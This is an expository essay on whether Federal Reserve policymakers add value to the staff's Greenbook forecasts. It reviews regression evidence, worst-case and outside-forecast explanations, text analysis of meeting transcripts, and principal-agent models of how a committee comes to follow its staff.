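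*X* = *a* + (*b* + *c*)*S* + *c*(*P* − *S*) + *e*.

The last bracket is the Committee's departure from the staff forecast, and *c* is the share of that departure that proved justified on average. If *c* is 0.4 and the Committee forecasts half a point more inflation than the staff, inflation tends to be 0.2 points higher than the staff forecast. Because *c* can be estimated only from these departures, it is hard to estimate when they are small.

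The standard error of *c* is roughly the typical unexplained error divided by the product of the typical size of the departures and the square root of the number of forecasts. For inflation, the unexplained error was about 0.8 points and the departures had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points. With 68 forecasts, this gives 0.8 ÷ (0.28 × √68), or about 0.35, close to the 0.37 in the table. Departures twice as large would have halved the standard error.

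With a standard error of 0.37, the true weight on the Committee's inflation forecast could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. This range excludes 1, so members did not make full use of the staff forecast. But it includes 0.5, a weight at which their departures from the staff forecast would be quite useful. For growth, the plausible range is about −0.4 to 1.7, which includes both 0 and 1.

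Even these ranges may be too narrow. The 68 forecasts cover only 24 years, and a surprise in one year can cause errors in up to three forecasts. The growth result after 1991 depends on 33 forecasts of just 12 years. When Romer and Romer left out a single forecast, the one for 1982 that members made in July 1981, the growth results moved strongly in the Committee's favor, but the inflation results hardly changed.

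Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, reexamined the same data and found a correlation between the staff's and the Committee's forecasts of 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. They also compared median squared errors, which a few very bad forecasts cannot distort. For inflation, the medians were 0.19 for the staff and 0.28 for the Committee, far below the averages in the table, so a minority of large misses accounted for most of the average error in both. By the median, the staff were still more accurate on inflation, the Committee was more accurate on growth, and the two were almost equal on unemployment.

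Franses and colleagues object mainly to the use of ordinary regression, which is biased when an explanatory variable contains noise. They think of the Committee's forecast as expertise plus noise, so they used a method that relies only on the part of the forecasts that past inflation, unemployment and growth can predict. For inflation, this gave weights of 4.77 on the staff's forecast and −3.64 on the Committee's, with standard errors above 2. For unemployment and growth, no weight was statistically significant.

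Those estimates are too imprecise to overturn the original ones. The objection also matters less for someone who wants the best prediction from both published forecasts than for someone who wants to know whether members know more than their published forecasts show. The first person has to use the Committee's forecasts as published, including the noise.

Franses and colleagues also conclude that the Committee has significant expertise, because earlier forecasts and economic data help to predict its forecast even after allowing for the staff's. This shows that members used something besides the current Greenbook, but not that it improved their forecasts. Franses and colleagues judged the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts "equally good or equally bad".

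### Were members forecasting worst cases?

Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, accept the Romers' findings but argue that the forecasts the Committee publishes are worst cases, which members do not intend to be accurate. In their account, members suspect that the staff's model of the economy is wrong but do not know how, so they want a policy that works tolerably well even if the model is wrong. To find this robust policy, they imagine that the model is wrong in an especially harmful way and choose the best response.

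A much simpler example than theirs shows how the idea works. Suppose the staff forecast 3 percent inflation, with the possible outcomes spread around it in a bell curve with a variance of 1. The Committee's target is 2 percent, and its loss from inflation of *x* percent is (*x* − 2)²/2, so large misses are disproportionately costly. To construct the worst case, multiply the staff's probability of each outcome by exp(loss/5). Inflation of 2 percent keeps its original weight, 4 percent gets about 1.5 times as much, and 5 percent gets about 2.5 times as much. The result, apart from a scaling factor, is

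exp(−(*x* − 3)²/2) × exp((*x* − 2)²/10) = constant × exp(−0.4(*x* − 3.25)²).

This is another bell curve, centered on 3.25 percent with a variance of 1.25. A Committee that reasoned this way would publish 3.25 percent and set interest rates accordingly, even if it had no evidence that the staff's forecast of 3 percent was too low.

The number 5 represents how much the Committee trusts the staff's model. The higher the number, the closer the worst case stays to 3 percent. At 1 or below, the extra weight on extreme outcomes grows so quickly that there is no worst case to plan for. Ellison and Sargent's model has a similar region, which they call "neurotic breakdown", where the policymaker has too many doubts to choose a policy.

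If the staff's model is right, the worst case is less accurate than the staff forecast and adds no information to it. To check whether this could explain the Romers' results, Ellison and Sargent simulated 68 periods of an artificial economy in which the Committee publishes worst-case forecasts. For inflation, the regression weights were 1.22 on the staff forecast and −0.16 on the Committee's, similar to the 1.10 and −0.10 found in real data. The Committee's mean squared error was also larger, at 4.26 against the staff's 3.36.

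If they are right, it is unfair to judge the Committee by whether its forecasts are more accurate than the staff's. They quote Vincent Reinhart, a former director of monetary affairs at the Fed, who made a related point about the Romers' paper: members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their different views of the outlook inform their decision.

But the simulation shows only that worst cases could produce these results. Poor forecasting could produce them too, so to support the worst-case theory, researchers would need to confirm predictions that don't also follow from poor forecasting.

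One such prediction is that when inflation is below target, members who publish worst cases should not forecast consistently higher inflation than the staff. In the simple example, the worst case is always further from the target than the staff forecast, on the same side. If the target is 2 percent and the staff forecast 1.2 percent, the worst case is 1.0 percent. In December 2015, with a 2 percent target, the staff did forecast 1.2 percent inflation for 2016, but the median member forecast 1.6 percent. According to Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast*, which covers 2007 to 2017, the median member's inflation forecast was above the staff's in 75 percent of comparisons and below it in only two out of 142.

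Ellison and Sargent could reply that the worst case in their full model depends on how the economy develops over many years, not just on the distance from the target. They needed this argument for unemployment because the Committee's unemployment forecasts from 1979 to 2001 were on average 0.06 points lower than the staff's, which looks optimistic. Ellison and Sargent argue that low unemployment combined with high inflation can signal worse trouble later. Their model can reproduce both this difference and the Committee's higher inflation forecasts, but only after they choose two parameters to match these two averages. The match therefore shows little more than that their explanation is possible.

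The growth forecasts after 1991 are also hard to explain as worst cases. Worst cases calculated from the staff's forecasts would contain no extra information, but the Committee's forecasts in that period seem to have contained a good deal. Members also talked as though their forecasts were what they expected to happen. In February 1991, for example, Alan Greenspan, then the chair, told the Committee that the staff's inflation forecast was too high, and cited companies' pricing and conversations with "a lot of people". Some members may well have adjusted their forecasts out of caution, but the evidence that the Committee as a whole published worst cases is weak.

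### A pull toward outside forecasts

A simpler explanation is that members moved toward outside forecasts. The staff forecast stays secret for five years, but members had to defend theirs before Congress and the press. Until 2000, the Fed's reports to Congress often printed the White House's forecasts for comparison. In *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, Nunes tested whether the White House's forecasts and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) could explain the Committee's departures from the staff forecast.

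Forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) and the White House predicted the Committee's departures from the staff forecast to a considerable extent. In at least three-quarters of cases, the Committee departed from the staff forecast in the same direction as the SPF. On average, members moved about a quarter of the way from the staff forecast toward the White House's for inflation, and about 40 percent of the way for unemployment. Differences between the White House and staff forecasts explained between a quarter and a half of the variation in the Committee's departures, depending on the variable.

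Suppose the staff forecast 3 percent inflation and the White House forecasts 4. Nunes's equation then puts the Committee's forecast at about 3.3 percent, close to the 3.25 percent in the worst-case example, so a single departure from the staff forecast is not enough to tell which explanation is right. They can be told apart only when outside forecasts differ from the worst case. Nunes points out that private forecasters do not set interest rates and have no reason to publish worst cases, and that an administration usually has political reasons to be optimistic. If the Committee's numbers were worst cases, it is odd that they moved toward forecasts from people with such different motives. Still, he regards the two explanations as complementary.

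He doesn't claim to have shown that outside forecasts caused the Committee's departures from the staff's forecast, since members may have reached the same views independently. But the outside forecasters finished before the staff did, so they were not copying the Committee, and members who agreed with them were not relying on newer data than the staff had.

Whether this was a mistake depends on the variable. To minimize squared errors, members should have given the White House's inflation forecast a weight of about zero, but they behaved as if the right weight were 0.25. They should have given the SPF's growth forecasts a weight of about 0.42 rather than the 0.25 they actually gave them.

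Nunes also calculated what the Committee would have forecast if it had started from the staff's numbers and moved part of the way toward the SPF. For inflation, the mean squared error of this artificial forecast was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the staff and 0.82 for the Committee. For growth, it was 1.69, compared with 1.79 for the staff and 1.62 for the Committee. A mechanical move toward the outside consensus would therefore account for most of the accuracy that members lost on inflation and more than half of what they gained on growth.

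Some of what looks like members' own judgment was therefore probably the conventional view outside the Fed. Using that view may be reasonable. Forecasters often recommend averaging several forecasts, because the one with the best past record may not stay the best, and Nunes notes that the Committee's weights usually fell between equal averaging and full reliance on past accuracy. But a committee that departs from its staff in this way has replaced some of its dependence on the staff's forecast with dependence on outside forecasts.

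### Later evidence, and what members put into words

*The FOMC versus the Staff: Do Policymakers Add Value in Their Tales?* (Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen, 2023), a Cleveland Fed working paper, extended the Romers' regression to 2017. The Committee did better than in the Romers' results, but the staff's inflation forecast still had the larger weight, a statistically significant 0.65 compared with 0.25 for the Committee's. The weights for unemployment were 0.30 on the staff and 0.61 on the Committee, and those for growth were 0.22 and 0.54. None of the four weights for unemployment and growth is statistically significant, a common problem when the forecasts being compared are nearly identical.

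Filippou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether members add information that a single number cannot convey. For example, a member who forecasts 2 percent growth may be confident of it or seriously worried about a recession. They analyzed 77 meeting transcripts from 1979 to 2017 and the staff document matching each one. Their simplest measure was how often the word "risk" appeared in each text, and their more elaborate methods included a language model that sorted paragraphs by topic and tone.

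When members talked more about risk, growth tended to turn out lower, and unemployment higher, than the numerical forecasts implied. Adding two counts of the word "risk", one for each type of document, raised the share of variation that the regression explained from 36 to 43 percent for growth and from 68 to 76 percent for unemployment, but left it at 87 percent for inflation. The staff's and members' words helped predict inflation only when Filippou and colleagues added many more measures.

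Members' discussions therefore seem to contain information that their forecasts leave out, which is a reason not to judge members by their forecasts alone. However, these gains do not measure what anyone could have predicted at the time.

The weights were set with hindsight, and Filippou and colleagues tried more than ten measures for each type of document. The meetings also took place about a week after the staff had finished writing, so members may sometimes have sounded more worried simply because the latest news was worse.

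Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff forecast in more recent years, and that they added more when economic conditions were unfavorable or uncertain. In a passage quoted on the economics blog The Unassuming Economist (2018), they suggest this is because judgment, though it can introduce psychological biases, can also make up for the limitations of models, and may help most when events have no close precedent.

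The Cleveland Fed paper offers some support. When Filippou and colleagues estimated the weights for the upper end of the range of unemployment outcomes instead of the average, the Committee's forecast had a weight of 0.94 and the staff's had zero, though the Committee's weight was only marginally significant. There have been few deep recessions since 1979, and members did not forecast well in all of them. The July 1981 forecast that hurt the Committee's record in Romer and Romer's data came just as a severe recession was beginning.

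In ordinary times, there has been little to choose between the two. Brookings measured the average gap between the median member's forecast and the staff's from 2007 to 2017:

| Average gap, in percentage points | Same year | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Inflation | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

These gaps are small compared with the forecast errors. The staff's unemployment forecasts for two years ahead typically miss by almost 1.5 percentage points, about six times the average gap between the staff and the median member. Brookings found that the two were almost equally accurate and that their errors were highly correlated, so both usually missed in the same direction. The Committee's median therefore gives members little independent check on the staff forecast.

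### Individual members

Individual members' forecasts can contain useful information that the committee's median does not show. Ellis and Liu (2013), in *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?*, compared the governors in Washington with the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The presidents tended to forecast higher inflation, higher growth and lower unemployment than the governors. The presidents' forecasts added information to the staff's on growth and unemployment, and the governors' forecasts did so on inflation.

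The presidents' result makes sense, because they have their own research staffs and contacts with local businesses. The governors' result is more surprising, since they work alongside the Board staff whose forecast they would be improving. It is also hard to reconcile with the Romers' finding that the Committee as a whole added nothing to the staff's inflation forecast. Combining the two groups may have hidden what the governors knew.

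Individual forecasts are harder to judge in one respect, because each member assumes the monetary policy he or she considers appropriate, which may not be the policy the Committee adopts. A member who wants much higher interest rates may forecast low inflation, fail to persuade the Committee, and then appear to have misunderstood the economy.

Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, disagreed with his colleagues because he had a different view of how the economy worked. As a governor, he submitted quarterly projections from 2007 to 2011, which the Fed released years later. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint compared his projections and transcript remarks with those of the other members.

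As the financial crisis receded, most officials thought that 9 percent unemployment meant the economy had plenty of spare capacity, which would hold prices down. Warsh thought that the crisis, together with regulatory, fiscal and trade policies he considered hostile to growth, had done lasting damage to the economy's capacity to produce. If so, much of the unemployment was not spare capacity and would do less to restrain inflation.

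Growth did disappoint, as Warsh and his colleagues had feared. But for most of the following decade, inflation was lower than officials expected, and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 2020, far below what even the most optimistic of them had thought likely. High inflation came about ten years after Warsh's warnings, following a pandemic and heavy government stimulus. Adopting his own judgment on inflation would have made the Committee's forecasts less accurate over the years that its 2011 decisions could affect.

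## How closely do the committee's decisions follow the staff?

The Fed's interest rate decisions closely track its staff's documents. A small set of staff forecasts accounts for about half of the variation in rate changes between 1982 and 2008, and a model that also uses the documents' wording accounts for nearly all of it. This could be because members simply deferred to the staff, because they followed the same economic news, or because the staff wrote with the chair's views in mind. When members' forecasts differed from the staff's, rates tended to move in the direction of the members' view, so the Committee probably did not just defer, though the evidence for this is thin.

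### Predicting rate changes from the forecast

The staff forecast contains no recommended interest rate, so researchers can't count how often the Committee followed the staff's advice. Instead, they estimate how the Committee usually responds to a given forecast, then measure how far each decision differed from that response.

Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, did this for 1969 to 1996. They used the Fed's records to work out what change in the federal funds rate, its main policy rate, the Committee intended at each meeting. Then they ran a regression that looks like this in simplified form:

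intended change = *a* + *b* × (rate before the meeting) + *c* × (forecasts) + *d* × (revisions to forecasts) + shock

The forecasts cover growth and inflation from the previous quarter to two quarters ahead, plus current unemployment. The revisions are changes in the growth and inflation forecasts since the last meeting. If the Committee usually raises the rate 0.25 points in response to a particular set of forecasts, but this time raises it 0.75 points, the extra 0.5 points is the monetary policy shock.

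How much of the variation in rate changes the forecasts explain depends on the years studied. *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* (Croushore and van Norden, 2018) extended the data to December 2008 and found that the Romers' equation explained between 23 and 31 percent, depending on the sample. *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks* (Aruoba and Drechsel, 2024) used data starting in October 1982 and found that the forecasts explained 50 percent. It left out the earlier years because the Fed had spent part of them targeting bank reserves, which let the funds rate swing widely.

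The unexplained half consists of shocks, which are responses to something missing from the equation. As Cochrane (2004) put it in *Comments on “A new measure of monetary shocks”*, "The Fed never rolls dice". The missing factor could be a falling dollar, political pressure, or something else that the staff wrote, so the unexplained half does not necessarily reflect the members' own judgment.

An estimated policy shock could also be a change in what the Committee wanted. Ahn, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Text Sentiment About Monetary Policy*, estimated that the inflation target members had in mind varied widely in the 1970s and 1980s, fell in the 1990s and then settled slightly below 2 percent. They also found that the Committee responded more to employment after the mid-1990s. A member who accepts every number in the staff forecast still has to decide how much inflation to tolerate, and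 an equation with fixed coefficients will treat some changes in that decision as shocks.

The Romers wanted to find rate changes that were unrelated to the economic outlook, so that they could study what rate changes do to the economy. They were not trying to measure the staff's influence. Cochrane points out that a poor fit helps with this, because it leaves more shocks to study. He had assumed that the Greenbook was "just a staff-amusement exercise", but the Romers' evidence persuaded him that it was a good summary of what the Fed knew about the future.

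### Budget forecasts and the staff's wording

Some of the Romers' shocks are responses to other parts of the Greenbook. The Greenbook also contains forecasts of the federal budget, which the Romers' equation leaves out. When Croushore and van Norden added the staff's forecast of the budget balance, adjusted for the business cycle, the share of variation the equation explained rose from 29 to 36 percent. Adding the unadjusted balance as well raised the share to 39 percent.

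The individual shocks changed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.92 between the old and new series. But their estimated cumulative effect on the funds rate changed by more than 2.5 percentage points at times in the mid-1970s.

This shows that the Committee took the budget into account, but not that it relied on the staff to do so. Fed chairs have often said in public that they respond to the budget. William McChesney Martin said in 1965 that monetary policy "must adapt itself to the hard facts of the budget", and newspapers reported those facts. The staff did add to this public information by forecasting tax receipts more accurately than the Congressional Budget Office, which has to assume that current law will stay in force.

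Aruoba and Drechsel went further by using the text of the documents. They collected the Greenbooks, the first part of the later Tealbook, and the Beige Book, which describes conditions in each Federal Reserve district. They left out the separate book of policy options because its hypothetical scenarios might distort their measure of the staff's outlook.

They picked 296 economic terms that appear often, such as "inflation expectations" and "consumer confidence". For each mention of a term, they looked at the ten words on either side, adding a point for every positive word and subtracting one for every negative word. This gave each term a score at every meeting. The score for "credit", for example, fell sharply in both the 1991 recession and the financial crisis of 2007–09.

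They then tried to explain the rate changes at 210 meetings from October 1982 to October 2008:

| Information in the model | Variables | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The Romers' forecasts | 19 | 50% |
| A larger set of staff forecasts | 133 | 55% |
| Those forecasts and the wording scores | 429 | 65% |
| The same, with squared terms | 858 | 75% |
| Forecasts, current wording and wording from four earlier meetings | 1,613 | 87% |
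| The same, with squared terms | 3,226 | 94% |

The 94 percent figure measures how well the model fits the meetings used to estimate it, and the model would probably predict new meetings less well. An ordinary regression with 3,226 variables could fit 210 meetings perfectly even if the variables had nothing to do with the decisions. Aruoba and Drechsel limited this problem by using a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. They set the penalty by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the meetings and checking how well the model predicted them. The rise from 55 to 65 percent is easier to interpret, because the only new information is the wording of the current documents.

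The wording matters partly because a modal forecast leaves out lopsided risks. Michael Prell, then the Board's research director, told the Committee in July 1996 that the staff tried to point out such risks. Aruoba and Drechsel found that the overall tone of the text accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the errors of the staff's year-ahead unemployment forecasts. When the text was more upbeat, unemployment tended to turn out lower relative to the forecast. So a member who reacted to the staff's warnings instead of their headline numbers would look independent in the Romers' equation despite relying on the staff.

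Members can also depart from the baseline forecast by adopting one of the staff's alternative scenarios. *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* counts 1,265 of these, typically spread around the baseline. A member who expects a deeper recession than the baseline shows may have got the idea from a scenario in the same staff document.

The 94 percent figure could also overstate agreement, because the model measures whether decisions were predictable from the documents. Suppose members always thought the staff were too optimistic about growth and set the rate a quarter point lower than the forecasts implied. The model would treat this habit as a normal response to the documents. Aruoba and Drechsel acknowledge that more frequent disagreement would have shown up as systematic policy.

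Adding information about who was on the Committee improved the model's fit by less than 0.1 percent. The model already explained 94 percent of the variation, which left little for membership to explain, so this isn't strong evidence that members were interchangeable.

### When members disagreed with the staff

A more direct test is to look at what happened to interest rates when members' forecasts differed from the staff's. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Romer and Romer compared these differences with their monetary policy shocks from 1979 to 1996:

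shock = *a* + *b* × (Committee forecast − staff forecast) + *e*

If members had set rates using only the staff's numbers, *b* would be zero. Here are the estimates with each variable tested separately:

| Committee forecast one point above the staff's | Associated policy shock, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.31 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Growth | +0.31 | 0.16 |

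All three estimates have the expected sign. The Committee set higher rates than usual when it expected more inflation or growth than the staff did, and lower rates when it expected more unemployment. Romer and Romer call the results marginally significant, but that overstates the inflation result. If there were no real link, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in eight. When they included all three differences in one equation, the estimates shrank, none was significant on its own, and the equation explained 17 percent of the variation in the shocks.

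The effects were also small in practice, because members rarely disagreed with the staff by a full point. For inflation, a typical difference of 0.28 points implies a shock of less than 0.1 points, whereas the Fed now usually moves its rate in steps of 0.25 points.

The true link between high forecasts and high rates might be stronger, because members revised their forecasts after the meeting. If the Committee had just raised rates unexpectedly, some members would probably have lowered their forecasts of inflation and growth, which would hide part of the link.

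To see whether the forecast differences had actually influenced decisions, Romer and Romer read the transcripts of three meetings.

In July 1979, the Committee expected much more inflation than the staff did. Governor Henry Wallich thought that "we may be underestimating inflation" and wanted room to raise rates if the dollar fell. Robert Mayo, president of the Chicago Fed, called the staff forecast reasonable but expected less growth and more inflation, and he wanted to keep the funds rate at its relatively high level. The Committee kept policy tight despite high unemployment and fears of a recession, and Romer and Romer conclude that members' more pessimistic view of inflation was one of the reasons.

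The February 1991 meeting is the clearest case. Member after member said they expected weaker growth than the staff did, and therefore lower inflation. Greenspan remarked that they had all taken "pot shots at the Greenbook forecast", and he suggested rates might have to fall further "as insurance". Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, also thought the staff forecast was too optimistic and preferred to risk too much stimulus rather than too little.

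The February 1982 meeting fits less well. Members again expected much more inflation than the staff, and they again set a higher rate than usual. But the money supply had grown enormously the month before, and much of the discussion was about that. Members seem to have raised the rate to bring money growth back within its target range, so the disagreement over inflation may not have affected the decision.

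Romer and Romer chose these meetings because the forecasts differed by unusually large amounts and the shocks went in the expected direction, so they show how a forecast disagreement can affect a decision, but not how often it does. Testing the link would also require looking at meetings where members disagreed strongly with the staff but set rates as usual.

Aruoba and Drechsel read the transcripts of meetings with large shocks. The largest shock was in November 1984, when the Committee cut the rate by 0.75 percentage points and the staff's documents implied a cut of 0.53. The staff thought the slowdown might be only a pause in the recovery, but several participants found the forecast too optimistic.

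In November 1994, the documents implied an increase of 0.54 percentage points, but the Committee raised the rate by 0.75. This time it departed from the documents for strategic reasons, not because its forecast differed. Greenspan said that the Fed was behind the curve and that "a mild surprise would be of significant value".

In both cases, the staff's documents still account for more than two-thirds of the rate change. The Committee went further than usual but in the expected direction.

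### The staff's policy options

The staff also write the options that the Committee discusses, usually alternatives A, B and C, with B in the middle. In a Federal Reserve options book from September 2019, the staff describe these as a range of choices for both the policy rate and what the Committee tells the public. The staff can influence a decision this way without recommending anything, because most of the discussion will be about the options they wrote.

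The Committee does not have to choose one of the staff's options. In November 1994, the staff offered no change or an increase of 0.5 percentage points, and the Committee chose 0.75. In November 1984, one of the two options was no change, and the Committee made a large cut.

The Federal Reserve staff often seem to follow the Committee. In December 2019, all three policy alternatives they drafted kept the policy rate unchanged. The staff explained that the Committee's recent actions and communications had made a change unlikely unless the outlook shifted materially. In December 2020, they drafted the firmer guidance on bond purchases that participants had asked for.

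How often the Committee picks alternative B is weak evidence of how much it defers to the staff. If the staff write B to match what they expect most members to want, the Committee could choose it every time without deferring to anyone, and the count would measure how well the staff predict members' preferences.

The wording of the final statement gives a more detailed measure than a count of votes for B. *Deciphering Federal Reserve Communication via Text Analysis of Alternative FOMC Statements* (Doh, Song and Yang, 2020) treats each statement as a mixture of two staff drafts, a dovish one that favors easier policy and a hawkish one that favors tighter policy. A statement might be 70 percent dovish and 30 percent hawkish. This measure shows where the Committee ended up between the drafts, but not whether the staff influenced the decision by choosing how far apart to put them.

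### Deference, shared information or anticipation?

Pure deference is the easiest explanation to reject, because the 1991 transcript shows that members cut rates on the grounds that the staff were too optimistic about growth. Cochrane found no sign in the Fed's minutes of members deciding that "these nerds are wrong" and raising rates because of commodity prices, but that observation does not cover disagreements about growth. Partial deference is much harder to rule out, because the measured effects of disagreement are so small.

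Shared information could explain a lot of the agreement. Members' published forecasts were nearly identical to the staff's, so an equation that used members' own forecasts to explain rate changes might fit almost as well as one that used the staff's. To distinguish shared information from reliance on the staff, researchers need to know whether the Committee responds to things that only the staff know. If it does, it should raise rates when the staff expect more inflation than private forecasters do.

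The Romers found this pattern in earlier work, but Faust and colleagues showed that it depended on the sharp rate cuts of autumn 1984. Even in that episode, the Committee's November cut was larger than the staff's documents implied, partly because members doubted the staff's forecast.

Market interest rates provide some further evidence. If investors could predict the Committee's decisions from public news, they should be surprised by roughly the same decisions that the staff's confidential documents fail to explain. For scheduled meetings between 1991 and 2008, Aruoba and Drechsel found a correlation of 0.49 between surprises in market interest rates and their shocks, the part of each decision that the staff documents don't explain. For their ten largest shocks, the correlation was 0.77. Public information therefore probably explains a good part of the agreement between the staff and the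 Committee, but with a correlation of only 0.49, much of the agreement could have other causes.

Anticipation is the hardest to test. The staff finish their documents before the Committee votes, but they may already know what the chair wants, so influence may run both ways. The December 2019 options are direct evidence that the staff take the Committee's intentions into account. Their forecasts can also reflect those intentions. In November 1994, the staff assumed in their forecast that rates would rise by a total of 1.5 points over the following six months, which included a good deal of tightening that the Committee had not yet approved.

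A regression cannot show whether the Committee followed such a forecast or the staff correctly predicted the Committee's decision. Records of what the chair and senior staff discussed before the documents went out would help, but the meeting transcripts do not cover those conversations.

Researchers could also look for times when the staff forecast changed for reasons unrelated to the economy or the chair, such as a technical convention, and check whether decisions changed with it. December 2020 was nearly such a case. In their own projections, most participants replaced the staff's assumption of no further fiscal stimulus, but all three policy options kept the policy rate near zero, so the disagreement could hardly affect the rate decision.

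## Why can a committee with the final vote end up following its staff?

A committee that can reject its staff's advice may still follow it, either because members have chosen to leave questions of fact to the staff or because they know too little to overrule them. Following the staff is reasonable in both cases if the staff know more than the members and share their goals. If the staff have different goals, their advice is less informative, and members who take it at face value will move toward the policy the staff prefer. The Fed staff's forecasts show little sign of being slanted in this way, though the evidence is indirect.

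### Leaving the facts to the staff

In 1999 the economist Lars Svensson proposed dividing the work between staff and policymakers. The staff would estimate what each possible policy would do to the economy, and the committee would take those estimates as given and decide which outcome was best for society. For example, the staff might prepare several interest rate paths and show the inflation and output each would produce. Members would then choose the combination they liked best.

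Economists usually express such preferences as a loss function, which gives every outcome a score, with lower scores being better. A simple version is

loss = (inflation − 2)² + *λ* × (output gap)².

Here 2 percent is the inflation target, and the output gap is the percentage difference between output and its sustainable level. The weight *λ* is how much a member cares about output compared with inflation.

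Suppose the staff estimate that holding the interest rate steady would leave inflation at 3 percent and output at its sustainable level. Raising the rate would lower inflation to 2.5 percent but push output 1 percent below that level. The loss is 1 for holding and 0.25 + *λ* for raising. A member with a *λ* of 0.5 votes to raise, and a member with a *λ* of 1 votes to hold. They disagree only about values, which is the kind of disagreement Svensson wanted to leave to the committee.

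Svensson (2003) later argued that central banks with an inflation target should announce their loss function, including a number for *λ*. He suggested simple voting procedures that members could use to agree on the function and on a path for interest rates.

Some central banks, including those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, already organize policy around forecasts, as Woodford notes in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*. The FOMC is further from Svensson's scheme. Romer and Romer observe that much of its policy discussion is about what an action would do rather than which outcome would be more desirable.

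Romer and Romer would prefer something closer to Svensson's division. They thought the choice of who should forecast depends on who is better at it, which may vary between countries and periods, and so cannot be settled from first principles. Since committee members had added nothing to the staff's forecasts of inflation and unemployment, they suggested that the staff present options with a forecast outcome for each, and that members choose among them without debating the forecasts. They thought members in many other countries were even less likely to add useful information, because fewer of them are experts.

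The evidence supports only part of this recommendation. Romer and Romer tested forecasts of what would happen, but Svensson's division also relies on estimates of what would happen under each alternative policy. The Committee follows only one policy at a time, so nobody can directly check the estimates for the others, though a good record on ordinary forecasts is some reason to trust them.

Members have also sometimes been right to disagree with the staff. Romer and Romer read the transcripts of three meetings. Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast in 1979 and 1982, but closer to the Committee's in 1991. Under a strict division of labor, members would have had to accept the staff's less accurate forecast in 1991.

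### Why facts and values are hard to separate

The main objection to Svensson's division is that the choices staff make in preparing their estimates can change how members vote. The member with a *λ* of 1 voted to hold. If the staff had used a different but equally respectable model, in which the same rate increase lowers output by only 0.5 percent, her loss from raising would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and she would have voted to raise even though her values were the same.

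The baseline can have the same effect. In December 2020, the Fed staff assumed that Congress would pass no further stimulus. That was a defensible convention, but a member who accepted it would have expected a much weaker start to 2021 than most participants did.

Members also depend on the staff to tell them about risks. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that output will be at its sustainable level and a 20 percent chance that a recession will push it 5 percent below. The most likely output gap is zero, so a member who looks only at the staff's modal forecast sees no loss from output, but the average loss is 0.2 × 25*λ*, or 5*λ*. The Fed's staff describe such risks and write alternative scenarios, but they still decide which ones to include and how prominently.

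A weaker form of Svensson's division can survive this objection. Members could ask to see the same options under several models and baselines. It doesn't matter much which model and baseline the staff chose if members would vote the same way under all of them, but if their votes would change, they have to judge a question of fact for themselves.

### Formal and real authority

In Svensson's scheme, the committee decides to rely on its staff. A committee can also come to rely on its staff without deciding to, as *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains. The paper distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority.

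In their model, a principal and her agent must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one of them would be very harmful. Each can make an effort to investigate, which reveals either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Her favorite project is worth *B* to her, and his favorite is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely his interests match hers.

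If the principal's investigation succeeds, she chooses her own favorite. If only the agent's succeeds, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. She does this because his proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, doing nothing is worth zero, and choosing blindly could be disastrous. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term covers the cases in which the principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal could have rejected it.

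An obvious remedy is for the principal to investigate more, but this can backfire. The agent's investigation helps him get his favorite project only when the principal hasn't learned enough to overrule him, so he makes less effort if he expects her to investigate. For example, suppose his favorite project is worth 0.8 to him and an effort of *e* costs him *e*²/2. He then chooses *e* = 0.8 × (1 − *E*), with these results:

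| | Principal never learns (*E* = 0) | Principal learns half the time (*E* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of learning | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of them learns | 80% | 70% |
| Principal's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | 0.72*B* | 0.68*B* |
| Principal's payoff if *α* = 0.5 | 0.40*B* | 0.60*B* |

An agent works less when the principal investigates for herself. When their interests are close, the principal does better by not investigating, even ignoring the effort this saves her. When their interests are further apart, investigating is worth the loss of the agent's effort. In some cases the principal does best to give up the right to overrule the agent, because the agent then works harder.

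Not all checking discourages effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking improves behavior. At a central bank, economists may put less work into a forecast if they expect members to replace it, but more if they expect someone to score their past errors.

### How well does this describe the FOMC?

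Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give an agent more real authority, and some apply to the FOMC. One is urgency, because a principal with little time can check the agent's work only quickly. In December 2020, participants received the forecast eleven days before the meeting and the policy options five days before.

The number of policymakers may also matter. If several share the benefit of a good decision, each can leave the checking to the others. This could happen at the Fed, where nineteen policymakers take part in meetings. But having more people investigate can also make it more likely that one of them finds something, so a larger committee could rely on its staff either more or less.

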